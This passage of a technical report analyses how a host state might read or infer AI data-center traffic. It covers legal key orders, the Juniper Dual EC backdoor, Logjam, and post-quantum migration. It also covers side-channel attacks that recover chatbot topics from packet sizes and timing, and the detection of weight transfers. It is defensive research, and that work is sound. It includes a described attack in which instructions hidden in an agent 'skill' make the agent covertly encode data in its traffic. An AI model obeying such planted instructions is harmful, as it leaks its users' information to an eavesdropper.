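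The same secrecy might prevent a foreign AI developer from warning its customers. The judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress said that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with its own government. Britain let the company brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but not Congress. Official confirmation could also take nearly two years, as it did in Apple's case.

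Britain's notice to Apple concerns stored phone data. No public case shows a state using such a notice against the links between data centers, although the British power could probably reach them. An operator can make an order for keys less useful by having a separate company abroad generate and hold the long-term keys, so that the local subsidiary has none to hand over. But the state can then order a change to the system, as Britain did.

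### Equipment that someone has weakened

A state that weakens the encryption equipment can read the traffic without the operator's help. The longest-running known example is Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, citing an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had its machines use ciphers the agencies could break. During parts of the 1980s, these machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The CIA kept its stake until 2018.

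Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, was not under an intelligence agency's ownership, but someone changed its code. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the case from dozens of versions of the software in Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, which companies used for VPNs. Since 2008 the software had produced its random numbers with Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed. Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know a secret number d for which P = dQ, and can then decrypt VPN traffic as follows:

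1. At the start of a session, the firewall sends a nonce, a random number that both sides mix into the keys. In NetScreen devices it contained 30 of the 32 bytes that describe one point from the generator.
2. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing two bytes.
3. He multiplies the resulting point by d, which gives him the generator's next internal state.
4. From this state he predicts the "random" secret that the firewall will use in its Diffie-Hellman exchange, and he computes the session keys.

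In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, and the company shipped the altered software until it discovered the change in December 2015. To prove that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a firewall, installed a Q of their own, and decrypted VPN connections using only each connection's packets, which a tap at a landing station could have captured.

Juniper said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled the output of Dual EC. That generator never ran, because two routines shared a loop counter. A laboratory that certified the product for US government use missed this bug, as did several experienced researchers who knew they were looking for one. The researchers could not establish who changed the point Q in 2012, or whether anyone knew the secret value d for the original point. Juniper's first repair only restored the original point.

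An operator could not have found the problem by examining its own traffic, because output from Dual EC looks random to anyone without d. Searching copied traffic for known text would not have revealed it either. A second encryptor from an unrelated supplier would have protected the content, which is one purpose of the NSA's two-layer rule for classified data. A strong secret shared in advance would also have helped with IKEv1, the older version of the protocol IPsec gateways use to agree on keys, because IKEv1 mixes the secret into the session keys. IKEv2 originally used such a secret only to authenticate the two ends.

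### A prime number that many systems share

Different pairs of machines can use the same prime in Diffie-Hellman, so software makers built a few standard primes into their products. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) showed why this was a mistake with short primes. In the best known method of computing discrete logarithms, nearly all the work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and then break each connection that uses the prime with little extra computation.

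For a 1,024-bit prime, the most common size at the time, Adrian and colleagues estimated that the one-off work would take about 45 million years on one processor core. Breaking each connection would then take about 30 days on one core. Special-purpose hardware could cut the cost about eightyfold, so a machine worth a few hundred million dollars could break one such prime a year. From internet scans, they estimated that breaking the most useful prime would let an attacker decrypt connections to 66 percent of VPN servers and 26 percent of servers for SSH, the remote-login protocol. These figures are shares of servers, not of traffic, and assume typical settings on the connecting side.

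The team also ran the attack on a smaller scale. After a week of computation on one of the common 512-bit primes, they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Few connections normally used such short primes, but an attacker who could alter traffic could force them to. The attacker changed the client's opening message to request an obsolete cipher from the era of US export controls. The server's signature didn't cover the choice of cipher, so the client accepted the weak prime. The attacker then computed the keys and forged the final messages that should have exposed the change. Initially, 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to this attack, called Logjam, which TLS 1.3 prevents.

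The NSA probably exploited 1,024-bit primes, but this is unproven. The leaked documents describe a system that needs both sides of the VPN handshake, the encrypted traffic and any pre-shared key, and sends data to supercomputers to recover the session key. A discrete logarithm attack would need the same things, while malware on a gateway would need fewer. Two of the team's members, Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, wrote in Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015) that this explanation fit the known details better than any other, but that they could not prove it.

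Adrian and colleagues also pointed out that forward secrecy gives no protection when the attacker can break the key exchange itself. Some engineers had recommended 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman over stronger RSA keys (an older type of public key) because it kept past sessions safe if someone stole the server's key. The study advised operators to use elliptic curves, which have no known comparable shortcut, or primes of at least 2,048 bits. An AI company that controls both ends of its links can make this change easily, so the threat today is mostly to older equipment, such as a contractor's maintenance VPN.

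### Keys on equipment in the host country

Apple's arrangement in China is the clearest example of a foreign company moving keys into a host state. In February 2018 Apple transferred the iCloud data of its mainland Chinese users to a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Reuters reported that Apple would also store the keys in China for the first time. Chinese authorities could then demand a user's data under Chinese law, instead of having to go through the American legal system.

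The New York Times reported in 2021, from internal Apple documents, that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers in Apple's new data center in China. Apple had also given up the hardware vaults it used to store encryption keys elsewhere, because the Chinese government would not approve them. Apple said that it still controlled the keys, and the newspaper found no proof that the government had used its position to read the data. The case suggests that a host state can affect an operator's security through ordinary decisions about which equipment to permit.

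In an AI data center, the routers hold MACsec and IPsec keys and the front-end servers hold TLS keys. A state could copy a key from a router by sending in an official, recruiting a technician or breaking in over the network. It could also recover keys from discarded equipment. ESET, a Slovak security company, reported in 2023 that more than half of the used routers it had bought still contained their previous owners' full configurations, including keys and VPN credentials.

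Recent processors offer a partial defense called confidential computing. They encrypt data in memory so that the people who run the building cannot read it, and they can prove to a remote party which software they are running. An operator could keep a key abroad and release it only to a machine that provides this proof. In 2025, however, academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server chips in an attack called TEE.fail. They inserted a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access, which a host state can get more easily than most attackers.

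### Recording now and decrypting later

A state that cannot decrypt traffic today can store it in case it can do so later. The United States did this with Soviet telegrams from the 1940s in a project later called Venona. The Soviets had reused some keys meant to be used only once, which allowed American analysts to decrypt some of the messages, and they were still doing so in 1980. US law limits how long intelligence agencies may keep certain intercepted communications, usually to five years, but makes an exception for encrypted ones.

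The state need not wait for a scientific breakthrough. If a session lacks forward secrecy, the recording becomes readable as soon as someone steals or hands over a long-term key, possibly only months later. The main protocols differ on this point:

- **TLS 1.3** makes a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange in every ordinary connection. The exceptions are early data and a mode in which the two ends rely on a pre-shared key alone.
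- **TLS 1.2** allows the client to send the session secret encrypted to the server's long-term RSA key. Whoever later obtains that key can read every recorded connection of this kind.
- **IPsec** begins with a fresh exchange, but the gateways can derive later traffic keys from the first result without another exchange, as Checkoway and colleagues explain. Someone who breaks the first exchange then gets all the traffic keys derived from it. Administrators can require a fresh exchange each time.
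- **MACsec** on links between sites usually starts from a pre-shared key that an engineer has typed into both routers. One router generates each session key and sends it to the other, encrypted under a key derived from the pre-shared one.

MACsec with a pre-shared key, which large operators often use on their busiest inter-site links, has no forward secrecy. Although the routers may change session keys every few minutes, a state that recorded the link and later copied the pre-shared key could recover all of them. Operators can limit the damage by replacing the pre-shared key frequently or by having the routers create it with TLS. Many optical encryptors perform a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange, though this depends on the manufacturer.

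A state can store intercepted ciphertext until it is able to decrypt it, but the model weights inside become outdated roughly as fast as open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2024 that freely downloadable models were about a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag persists, a state that decrypted a two-year-old transfer of weights would usually get a model no better than one it could download. The old weights might still reveal private training data the model memorized, or help an attacker find weaknesses in a newer model built from them.

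Key theft is a greater danger to model weights than a future advance in mathematics, because a state that steals a key and decrypts recorded traffic three months later could obtain a model that is still current.

### Quantum computers and the new key exchange

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and quickly solve the discrete logarithm problem for primes and elliptic curves of any practical size. No existing machine is close to large enough, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. Craig Gidney of Google calculated in 2025 that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of such a machine, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. He and a colleague had put the figure at 20 million in 2019. Breaking the common elliptic curves would probably take a smaller machine.

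Ciphers such as AES, which encrypt the traffic itself, are much safer from quantum attack than the key exchange. The best known quantum attack would reduce the strength of a 256-bit key to roughly that of a 128-bit key, which is still too strong to break. The urgent task is therefore to replace the key exchange. Certificates can wait longer, because forging one after a connection has ended does not help anyone decrypt it.

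In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published ML-KEM, a replacement key-exchange method based on a different mathematical problem with no known efficient quantum attack. Software makers generally combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both.

TLS is furthest along in adopting post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it received used this method. That figure mostly reflects automatic browser updates, while data-center servers depend on their own software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has offered combined classical and post-quantum key exchange by default since version 3.5 in April 2025, but many systems run older versions. The type of key exchange is visible in the TLS handshake, so a state with limited storage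 could keep only the sessions that a quantum computer might decrypt.

**IPsec** has had a stopgap since 2020, when the IETF specified how to mix a pre-shared secret into IKEv2's session keys. If the secret is long and random, this restores the protection that the older protocol had in the Juniper case. A 2023 standard lets gateways combine several key exchanges, one of which can be ML-KEM, and some products, including the open-source strongSwan, support this. No public figures comparable to Cloudflare's are known for private tunnels.

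MACsec with a random 256-bit pre-shared key has no Diffie-Hellman exchange for a quantum computer to break. But if engineers sent the key through a web console or chat program protected only by an older key exchange, a state that recorded the delivery could eventually recover the key and decrypt the link. Routers that create their MACsec keys through TLS need the post-quantum version of TLS. Deployment figures for MACsec are also lacking.

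Several governments have set target dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography. In 2022 the NSA asked for routers and VPN equipment in US national security systems to use post-quantum algorithms by default by 2026 and exclusively by 2030. A 2024 NIST draft would discourage 2,048-bit RSA and methods of similar strength after 2030, and disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the highest-priority systems to migrate by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The EU's roadmap calls for high-risk uses to switch by the end of 2030. None of these targets directly binds a private AI developer's links in the Gulf, though they influence what equipment makers build.

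Switching to post-quantum encryption by the target date does not protect traffic that a state has already recorded. If an operator switches in 2030 and a capable quantum computer appears in 2036, traffic recorded in 2029 would become readable seven years later. By then a stolen model would probably have lost most of its value, but a government's confidential correspondence could still be sensitive. Operators should therefore start with the links that carry long-lived secrets, even if other links are busier.

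### Which defense fits which attack

| Route to the key | What the state needs | Main defense | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | Legal power over a company that can produce the key or change the system | A separate company abroad generates and holds long-term keys | Systems that the state can order the operator to redesign |
| Weakened equipment | Control of a supplier, or a way to alter its code | Two independent encryptors | A flaw that both encryptors share |
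| Weak shared prime | A copy of the handshake and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing | Elliptic curves or longer primes | Old equipment that accepts short primes |
| Equipment in the country | Entry to the building, an insider or a break-in over the network | Short-lived keys that the machines delete after use | Traffic that passes while the state has access |
| Recording for a quantum computer | Storage, and a machine that nobody has yet built | Post-quantum key exchange, or long random pre-shared keys | Everything recorded before the switch |

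These defenses work better for data leaving the country than for data entering it. Suppose the Abu Dhabi site sends a checkpoint to Europe. The European site can generate a key pair, keep the private key, and send only the public key to Abu Dhabi, where the server uses it to encrypt the file before it reaches any router. If the server deletes its temporary secrets, a state that seized it the next day could not decrypt its recording of the transfer, though it might still find the original checkpoint on a disk. When weights travel in the other direction, the Abu Dhabi site must have a key that decrypts them. The operator can create a new key for each delivery and delete it after use, which protects earlier recordings but not the weights on the machine.

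## Traffic analysis of encrypted packets

A host state that cannot get the decryption keys can still use traffic analysis to draw conclusions from the sizes, times and directions of the packets. Packet headers show an observer only what the protocol leaves unencrypted, such as a TLS record's length of 1,017 bytes. In traffic analysis, the observer compares a whole sequence of such lengths with sequences recorded earlier and may conclude, for example, that the user probably asked about money laundering. That conclusion is a probability, and its accuracy depends on the earlier recordings.

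The best evidence that traffic analysis works on AI traffic comes from chatbots. In experiments published since 2024, researchers have identified the topic of a conversation, and sometimes recovered part of its wording, from encrypted packets. They recorded their own traffic, close to the user or the server, and no public case shows a state doing the same at a landing station. The results apply to sites that answer queries. Recognizing a training run is a different problem, because a run doesn't stream text to a user word by word.

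### Why chatbot replies leak

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A long reply takes many seconds, so most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Each piece usually travels in its own TLS record, so the record sizes on the cable reflect the lengths of the pieces.

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the length of the text in encrypted packets from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its web chatbot, each packet contains one token and 102 bytes of fixed formatting, so an observer subtracts 102 to get the number of characters. DeepSeek's programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach the model, packs up to three tokens into a packet, with about 264 bytes of formatting for each. An 804-byte packet probably contains three tokens, since 3 × 264 is 792, which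 leaves 12 bytes for 12 characters of text. DeepSeek splits the contract term "severability" into "sever" and "ability," which an observer sees as lengths of 5 and 7 characters. OpenAI's GPT models split it into pieces of 2, 3 and 7 characters.

Packet timing also carries information. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. Correct guesses arrive together and a wrong one slows the reply, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than surprising text.

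In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into sentences. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27 percent of replies and inferred the topic of 53 percent. Some providers responded by padding packets or grouping tokens. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that these changes have made the attack ineffective. Later researchers therefore looked for attacks that still work when a packet contains several tokens.

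### Recognizing one topic

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on a single sensitive subject. Both worked at Microsoft. They chose the legality of money laundering and proceeded as follows for each of 28 models:

1. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and sent each one about 100 times, adding random spaces so that the provider could not reuse a stored answer.
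2. They sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each.
3. They recorded the encrypted replies and kept only the size of each TLS record and the gap before the next.
4. They trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering replies from the rest, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that they had kept out of the training.

Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the target, and recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. Raising the alarm threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The score is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and a perfect score is 100 percent. Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about the target, so random guessing would score about 50 percent.

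McDonald and Bar Or write that the classifier scored above 98 percent on 17 of the 28 models, but their results list only 13 at 98 percent or more. The figure of 17 fits a threshold of 97 percent. The classifier scored between 82 and 84 percent on Google's Gemini models and between 71 and 78 percent on Amazon's Nova models, so an observer would find their traffic harder to classify. Most of the classifier's accuracy came from record sizes. For one Mistral model, it scored 100 percent from sizes alone and 64 percent from timing alone, and timing alone never gave more than 86 percent.

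The design made the task easier because the 100 versions of the question were close paraphrases, while the comparison set was a random mix of Quora questions. The experiment did not include a set of similar questions on related topics, such as the legality of tax evasion. Replies to those might look very similar on the cable, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize short answers to legal questions as much as answers about money laundering.

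### Recovering text, models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the whole conversation, including the user's question. The attacker needs access to the same application as the victim and must know which model it runs on. He sends it thousands of questions like those he expects from the victim and stores each exchange with its traffic pattern. When he intercepts a victim's conversation, he finds the stored patterns most like the victim's. A language model on his own computer then writes a similar reply, using only tokens whose lengths fit the intercepted traffic. A second model guesses the question. He sends the guess to the application, compares the new pattern with the victim's, and repeats this with the better guesses for up to three rounds.

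In tests with medical and legal questions, the classifier picked the right topic out of ten between 73 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the application. Zhang and colleagues also report recovering 95 percent of conversations on average, but they counted any result at least 50 percent similar to the original. On the medical questions, the most similar stored examples already passed that mark on average before any reconstruction. A character-by-character comparison, where 1 is a perfect match, is more informative. By that measure, the similarity of the recovered replies from DeepSeek's chatbot rose from 0.42 to 0.90 on legal text, but only from 0.32 to 0.45 on medical text. The method seems to work best on formulaic writing such as contract clauses. Recovering 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in fees and took 150 hours of computing on graphics chips.

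In February 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier collected the abstracts of three papers, including McDonald and Bar Or's, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. The other two describe attacks that exploit methods for speeding up replies. In one, Carlini and Nasr measured when replies sped up or slowed down and identified the general topic, such as medical advice or programming help, with more than 90 percent precision on open-source systems. On OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, they could tell certain specific messages apart or infer the user's language. An attacker who also sent messages could recover phone and credit card numbers from the open-source systems.

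The other attack counts how many tokens speculative decoding delivers at each step. In a test with 50 possible prompts, where a random guess would be right 2 percent of the time, the researchers identified the correct prompt in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the decoding method. At a higher temperature, a setting that makes replies more random, they still identified the prompt almost every time for one decoding method, but accuracy for another fell to 24 percent. Picking a prompt from a known list of 50 is also far easier than identifying one from everything a user might type.

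Traffic can also reveal which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, recording 60,000 exchanges. From packet sizes, timing and bursts, their classifier identified the model 97.7 percent of the time and the kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7 percent of the time. They also recorded teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. The classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and it could still detect the task from a single agent's traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that a separate experiment, AgentPrint, achieved an F1 score, an average of precision and recall, of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a recording.

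A host state might value knowing which model a campus runs more than any single conversation. If the timing of replies from the campus suddenly changed, the state could suspect that the operator had installed a new model before announcing it. This is an inference that nobody has tested on a commercial data center. The ten models in the benchmark were small and ran on a single server with two graphics chips. On a busy commercial service, reply speed also depends on how many other users are waiting, which would probably make models harder to tell apart.

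All these attacks are passive. *SkillWatermark* describes a more active method, in which the attacker hides instructions in a "skill," a package that extends what an AI agent can do. The instructions make the agent produce traffic in a pattern that encodes information, which an observer on the network can read. This method doesn't require a large collection of recordings, but the attacker must first get the skill into the victim's agent.

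### How often an alarm is right

A high score in a test with equal numbers of target and ordinary conversations can conceal a practical problem. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are about the target. When it is low, even a rare mistake on ordinary conversations produces more alarms than the targets do:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

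Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of target conversations and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others, and one conversation in 10,000 is about the target. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, the state would receive on average 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 11,000 ordinary conversations.

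McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target conversation. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, meaning that the observer would miss 80 percent of the targets but raise no false alarms. For eight of those 17, they projected the same precision at 50 percent recall. Microsoft concluded that a government could reliably identify people asking about a monitored subject.

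This conclusion depends on a fairly small number of test conversations. At 50 percent recall, the projected precision for four models drops from 100 percent to 10.5 percent. One false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce that figure. A projection of 100 percent therefore probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. By a common statistical rule, an event that has not happened in *n* attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 0.13 percent. At that rate and 50 percent recall, fewer than 4 percent of alarms would be right, so the test is compatible with any precision from just under 4 percent to 100 percent.

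McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated and advise a cautious reading, but they also give reasons to expect better attacks. When they collected 121,111 conversations with one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An observer could also combine several conversations from one person. Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the target, and the detector from the example above checks two of a user's conversations and flags both. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that this user is a real case is nearly 99 percent. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because an accountant who often asks about financial rules could set off the same false alarm every week.

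A low base rate protects people in a crowd much better than it protects a suspect. If the state has reason to think there is a one in 20 chance that a person's next conversation will be about the target, an alarm from the same detector is right 98 percent of the time. The same applies when a state watches a single company's connection because it already expects to find something there.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

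McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses. Random padding adds text of random length to each part of the reply, so that the record size no longer matches the word's length. Token batching waits for several tokens and sends them together. Packet injection adds dummy packets at random moments. The table gives the classifier's scores on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where the defenses worked less well than on most other models.

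| Defense | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (on Microsoft's cloud) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Token batching, five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Reductions of a few points matter a great deal when few conversations are about the target, whereas almost half were in the test that produced these scores. In the original tests, a model that scored 93.4 percent already had a projected precision of only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical against its own service since it added random padding. That is plausible for mass surveillance, where few conversations are about the target, but less reassuring for someone the state already suspects.

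Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but results varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time and still gave scores of 99 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the projected precision was below 1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues simulated two defenses against their own attack, dummy packets and padding. Adding up to 20 percent more packets lowered the accuracy of topic recognition by only about two points on average. With 50 percent more, accuracy fell from above 90 percent to below 25 percent on DeepSeek's API, but stayed above 80 percent on a chatbot built on GPT, where it fell below 40 percent only when the number of packets doubled. Padding hid the word lengths, leaving the attacker with only the number of tokens in each burst. That number was useless on GPT-4o, but on DeepSeek's services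 the attacker could still use it to identify the right topic in 54 to 73 percent of cases. Sending packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate would hide both word lengths and token counts, but would use more bandwidth and add delay.

Some providers have acted on this research. Cloudflare began padding in 2024 after the first attack. Starting in June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers of the 28 models. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds a field named "obfuscation" that contains random text of varying length, and Microsoft copied it. Other providers declined to change anything or had not replied by November 2025. The high scores were all measured before the fixes.

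A provider's padding may also end before the reply reaches the user. Many companies build chatbots on another company's API. The provider pads its replies, but the padding ends at the chatbot company's server, which forwards the text to the user one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A host state that taps the line between users and a chatbot that forwards text without padding would see the unprotected pattern, even if the underlying model runs at a well-defended site.

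### Tests on data that was not encrypted

Claims about traffic analysis have often been poorly tested. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025) reviewed programs that are said to sort encrypted traffic by application or website. Most of the studies used a few recordings from before 2018. In the four most common collections, between 69.7 and 98.9 percent of the sessions were unencrypted. A collection meant to represent Tor, an anonymity network, was 89.3 percent unencrypted. A classifier tested on mostly readable data can appear to work on encrypted traffic even if it doesn't.

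The reviewers then tested how well two leading classifiers could sort TLS 1.3 traffic into ten classes. With all the data, they were 96 and 90 percent accurate. When the reviewers randomized the addresses and ports, accuracy fell to 51 and 62 percent. With only the encrypted content, it fell to 12 and 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Finally, the reviewers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, so that only the lengths remained. The second classifier improved to 39 percent, because it had been using the lengths all along and the ciphertext had only interfered.

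This finding refutes claims that ciphertext has recognizable patterns, but it does not undermine the chatbot attacks, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues excluded methods based on sizes and timing from their review, and the researchers who attacked chatbots recorded current TLS traffic themselves. The review indirectly supports those attacks, since length was the one thing a classifier could learn from an encrypted payload. A classifier that recognizes a service by its address has learned nothing general, but an intelligence agency that wants to know who is contacting a data center can simply read the address.

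### From the laboratory to the cable

Traffic from a submarine cable is much messier than traffic recorded in an experiment. McDonald and Bar Or recorded each conversation separately on rented cloud machines. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded theirs on the server that ran the experiment, and they assumed that the observer could tell where each conversation began and ended. They also assumed a closed world, in which every recording belongs to a category the classifier was trained on, whereas most traffic on a real link belongs to none of those categories.

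Distance disturbs the timing of packets, because routers delay them by varying amounts, but it does not change the lengths of the TLS records inside. The strongest results came from lengths, so distance alone would not ruin them. Zhang and colleagues worked with live commercial services, so their data already included ordinary network delays. They also simulated an observer who loses packets or records them in the wrong order. When 5 percent of packets were lost and another 5 percent were out of order, the attack still recognized the topic in at least 73 percent of cases. At 10 percent of each, accuracy stayed near 98 percent for medical questions to DeepSeek's chatbot but fell to 16 percent for the same questions to the GPT-based one.

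Maintaining such a system is a more lasting obstacle than noise. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that an observer needs separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and even then gets only a probable answer that does not identify the process or user behind the traffic. When a provider changes its model or packet format, old recordings become less useful. A well-funded agency could keep collecting new ones from public chatbots, where anyone can open an account, but not from a private service that runs only inside one company.

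The laboratory objection therefore applies more to an agency trying to search an entire cable than to a host state watching one campus. The state can put its splitter on the carrier's fiber just outside the site, where the timing is still clean, and install enough equipment to avoid losing packets.

### Many users in one tunnel

All these attacks start with the traffic of a single conversation. On an ordinary TLS connection, an observer can use the addresses and ports to separate one user's packets from everyone else's, but an IPsec tunnel or a MACsec link hides those fields. If an operator's inter-site link carries 2,000 replies at once, each sending 50 packets a second, the observer sees 100,000 packets a second and cannot read which reply each belongs to. None of the experiments described here recovered a conversation from such a mixture. *SkillWatermark* notes that another recent attack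 likewise assumes that the user has no VPN.

Mixing is therefore a strong defense against a state observing an inter-site link, provided the link is busy. In the early morning, or on a tunnel reserved for one customer, there may be little traffic to mix. Mixing also hides only individual conversations, because the tunnel's total volume remains visible.

The protection largely disappears if the state can also see the user's side of the connection, as it can for people who live in the host country. Their requests cross the local carrier's network before they reach the operator. On that stretch each reply travels in its own TLS connection, which the state can analyze without touching the tunnel. Microsoft advises worried users to add a VPN. A VPN hides which service a person is using, but the connection from their device to the VPN company still carries only that household's or office's traffic.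 If the user is doing little else online, the packets of a streamed reply keep their timing and, apart from a constant, their sizes.

A state with access to both ends of a connection could also match the traffic by its timing. If a reply leaves the data center in bursts and packets reach a particular home in the same pattern a fraction of a second later, the two probably belong to the same conversation. Anonymity networks such as Tor have long been vulnerable to this kind of matching. A host state would find it harder to use against customers abroad, unless an ally with access to their carrier shared what it saw.

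Padding that the provider adds before encryption still works against such a state, because the packets stay padded all the way to the user's device. The low base rate also still hampers any search of the whole population. But the state can use the carrier's records to link each line to a named customer, then combine weeks of weak evidence about that customer.

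## Whether a weight transfer shows in traffic volume

A shared tunnel leaves the total volume of traffic visible. That volume matters more for a model's weights than for a chatbot's replies, because the weights are among the largest files an AI company sends. From a carrier's exchange, a weight transfer looks like a burst of roughly predictable size between two sites. The host state can look for one by measuring only how many bytes pass and when.

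No known published experiment shows an observer recognizing a weight transfer on a cable. The evidence is arithmetic, developers' measurements of their own transfers, and the NSA's experience with Yahoo's mailboxes in 2012 and 2013.

### Size, speed and time

The size of a model depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

size in bits = number of parameters × bits per parameter

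time in seconds = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each comes to 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending it takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second and 20 seconds at 400. With ordinary 1,500-byte packets and MACsec, the headers, tags and gaps between frames add 7 or 8 percent, so the transfer at 100 gigabits a second takes about 86 seconds. This overhead hardly varies, so an observer can subtract it.

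Real transfers are often much slower than the line allows, because the servers and storage systems at each end cannot fill it. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports times for moving models between two of Amazon's cloud regions through object storage, where one site uploads a file and another downloads it. A 247-gigabyte model took 750 seconds, or about 2.6 gigabits a second. A model of about a trillion parameters took 87.5 minutes.

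Engineers can speed up a weight transfer by having many machines send parts of the model at once. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, did this when it trained its Composer 2 model, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the uploads could use all of the training cluster's outgoing bandwidth.

An observer cannot predict how long a transfer will last, but its volume doesn't depend on its speed. A 20-second burst at 400 gigabits a second and a 50-minute stream at 2.6 gigabits a second both carry about 1 terabyte. The observer can find the volume by adding up the traffic above the line's usual load.

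### A quiet wavelength and a busy link

Whether a weight transfer shows in traffic volume depends on what else the line carries. Suppose one operator has a dedicated 100-gigabit wavelength that normally carries 1 gigabit a second, and another has a 10-terabit link that normally carries 6 terabits a second. Each sends the same 1-terabyte model, either in 80 seconds or over ten hours.

| | Quiet wavelength | Busy link |
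|---|---|---|
| Usual traffic in 80 seconds | 10 gigabytes | 60 terabytes |
| Increase if the transfer takes 80 seconds | About a hundredfold | 1.7 percent |
| Usual traffic in ten hours | 4.5 terabytes | 27,000 terabytes |
| Increase if the transfer takes ten hours | 22 percent | 0.004 percent |

The fast transfer is unmistakable on the quiet wavelength. A carrier that supplies the circuit as an Ethernet service may not need a splitter to see it, since its own equipment counts the bytes on each port. If the carrier reads the counter every five minutes, the average rate would jump from 1 gigabit per second to almost 28. If the copy is spread over ten hours, the daily total still rises noticeably when the site's traffic is steady, but the increase would be lost if traffic normally varied by half from one day to the next.

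On the busy link, the transfer is hard to see even at full speed. If traffic over an 80-second period normally varies by 2 percent, the variation is 1.2 terabytes, which is more than the whole model. The operator could still reveal the transfer by using all the spare capacity, which would fill the link for two seconds.

These figures assume that the state sees only the total traffic volume. If the operator uses TLS alone, or reserves an IPsec tunnel for model files, the state can pick out the transfer from the other traffic however busy the cable is. A busy link hides the transfer only if the operator uses MACsec or puts all its traffic into one tunnel. Optical-layer encryption hides it even on the quiet wavelength.

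A transfer is also harder to see when it is split among many connections. A 10-terabit link might consist of 25 wavelengths of 400 gigabits each, and routers usually keep all the packets of one connection on the same wavelength so that they arrive in order. A single connection carrying the model at 100 gigabits a second would raise the load on its wavelength from 240 to 340 gigabits. Twenty-five connections of 4 gigabits each, spread evenly, would add less than 2 percent to the load on each wavelength. Operators already split large copies for speed, so they often conceal the transfer unintentionally.

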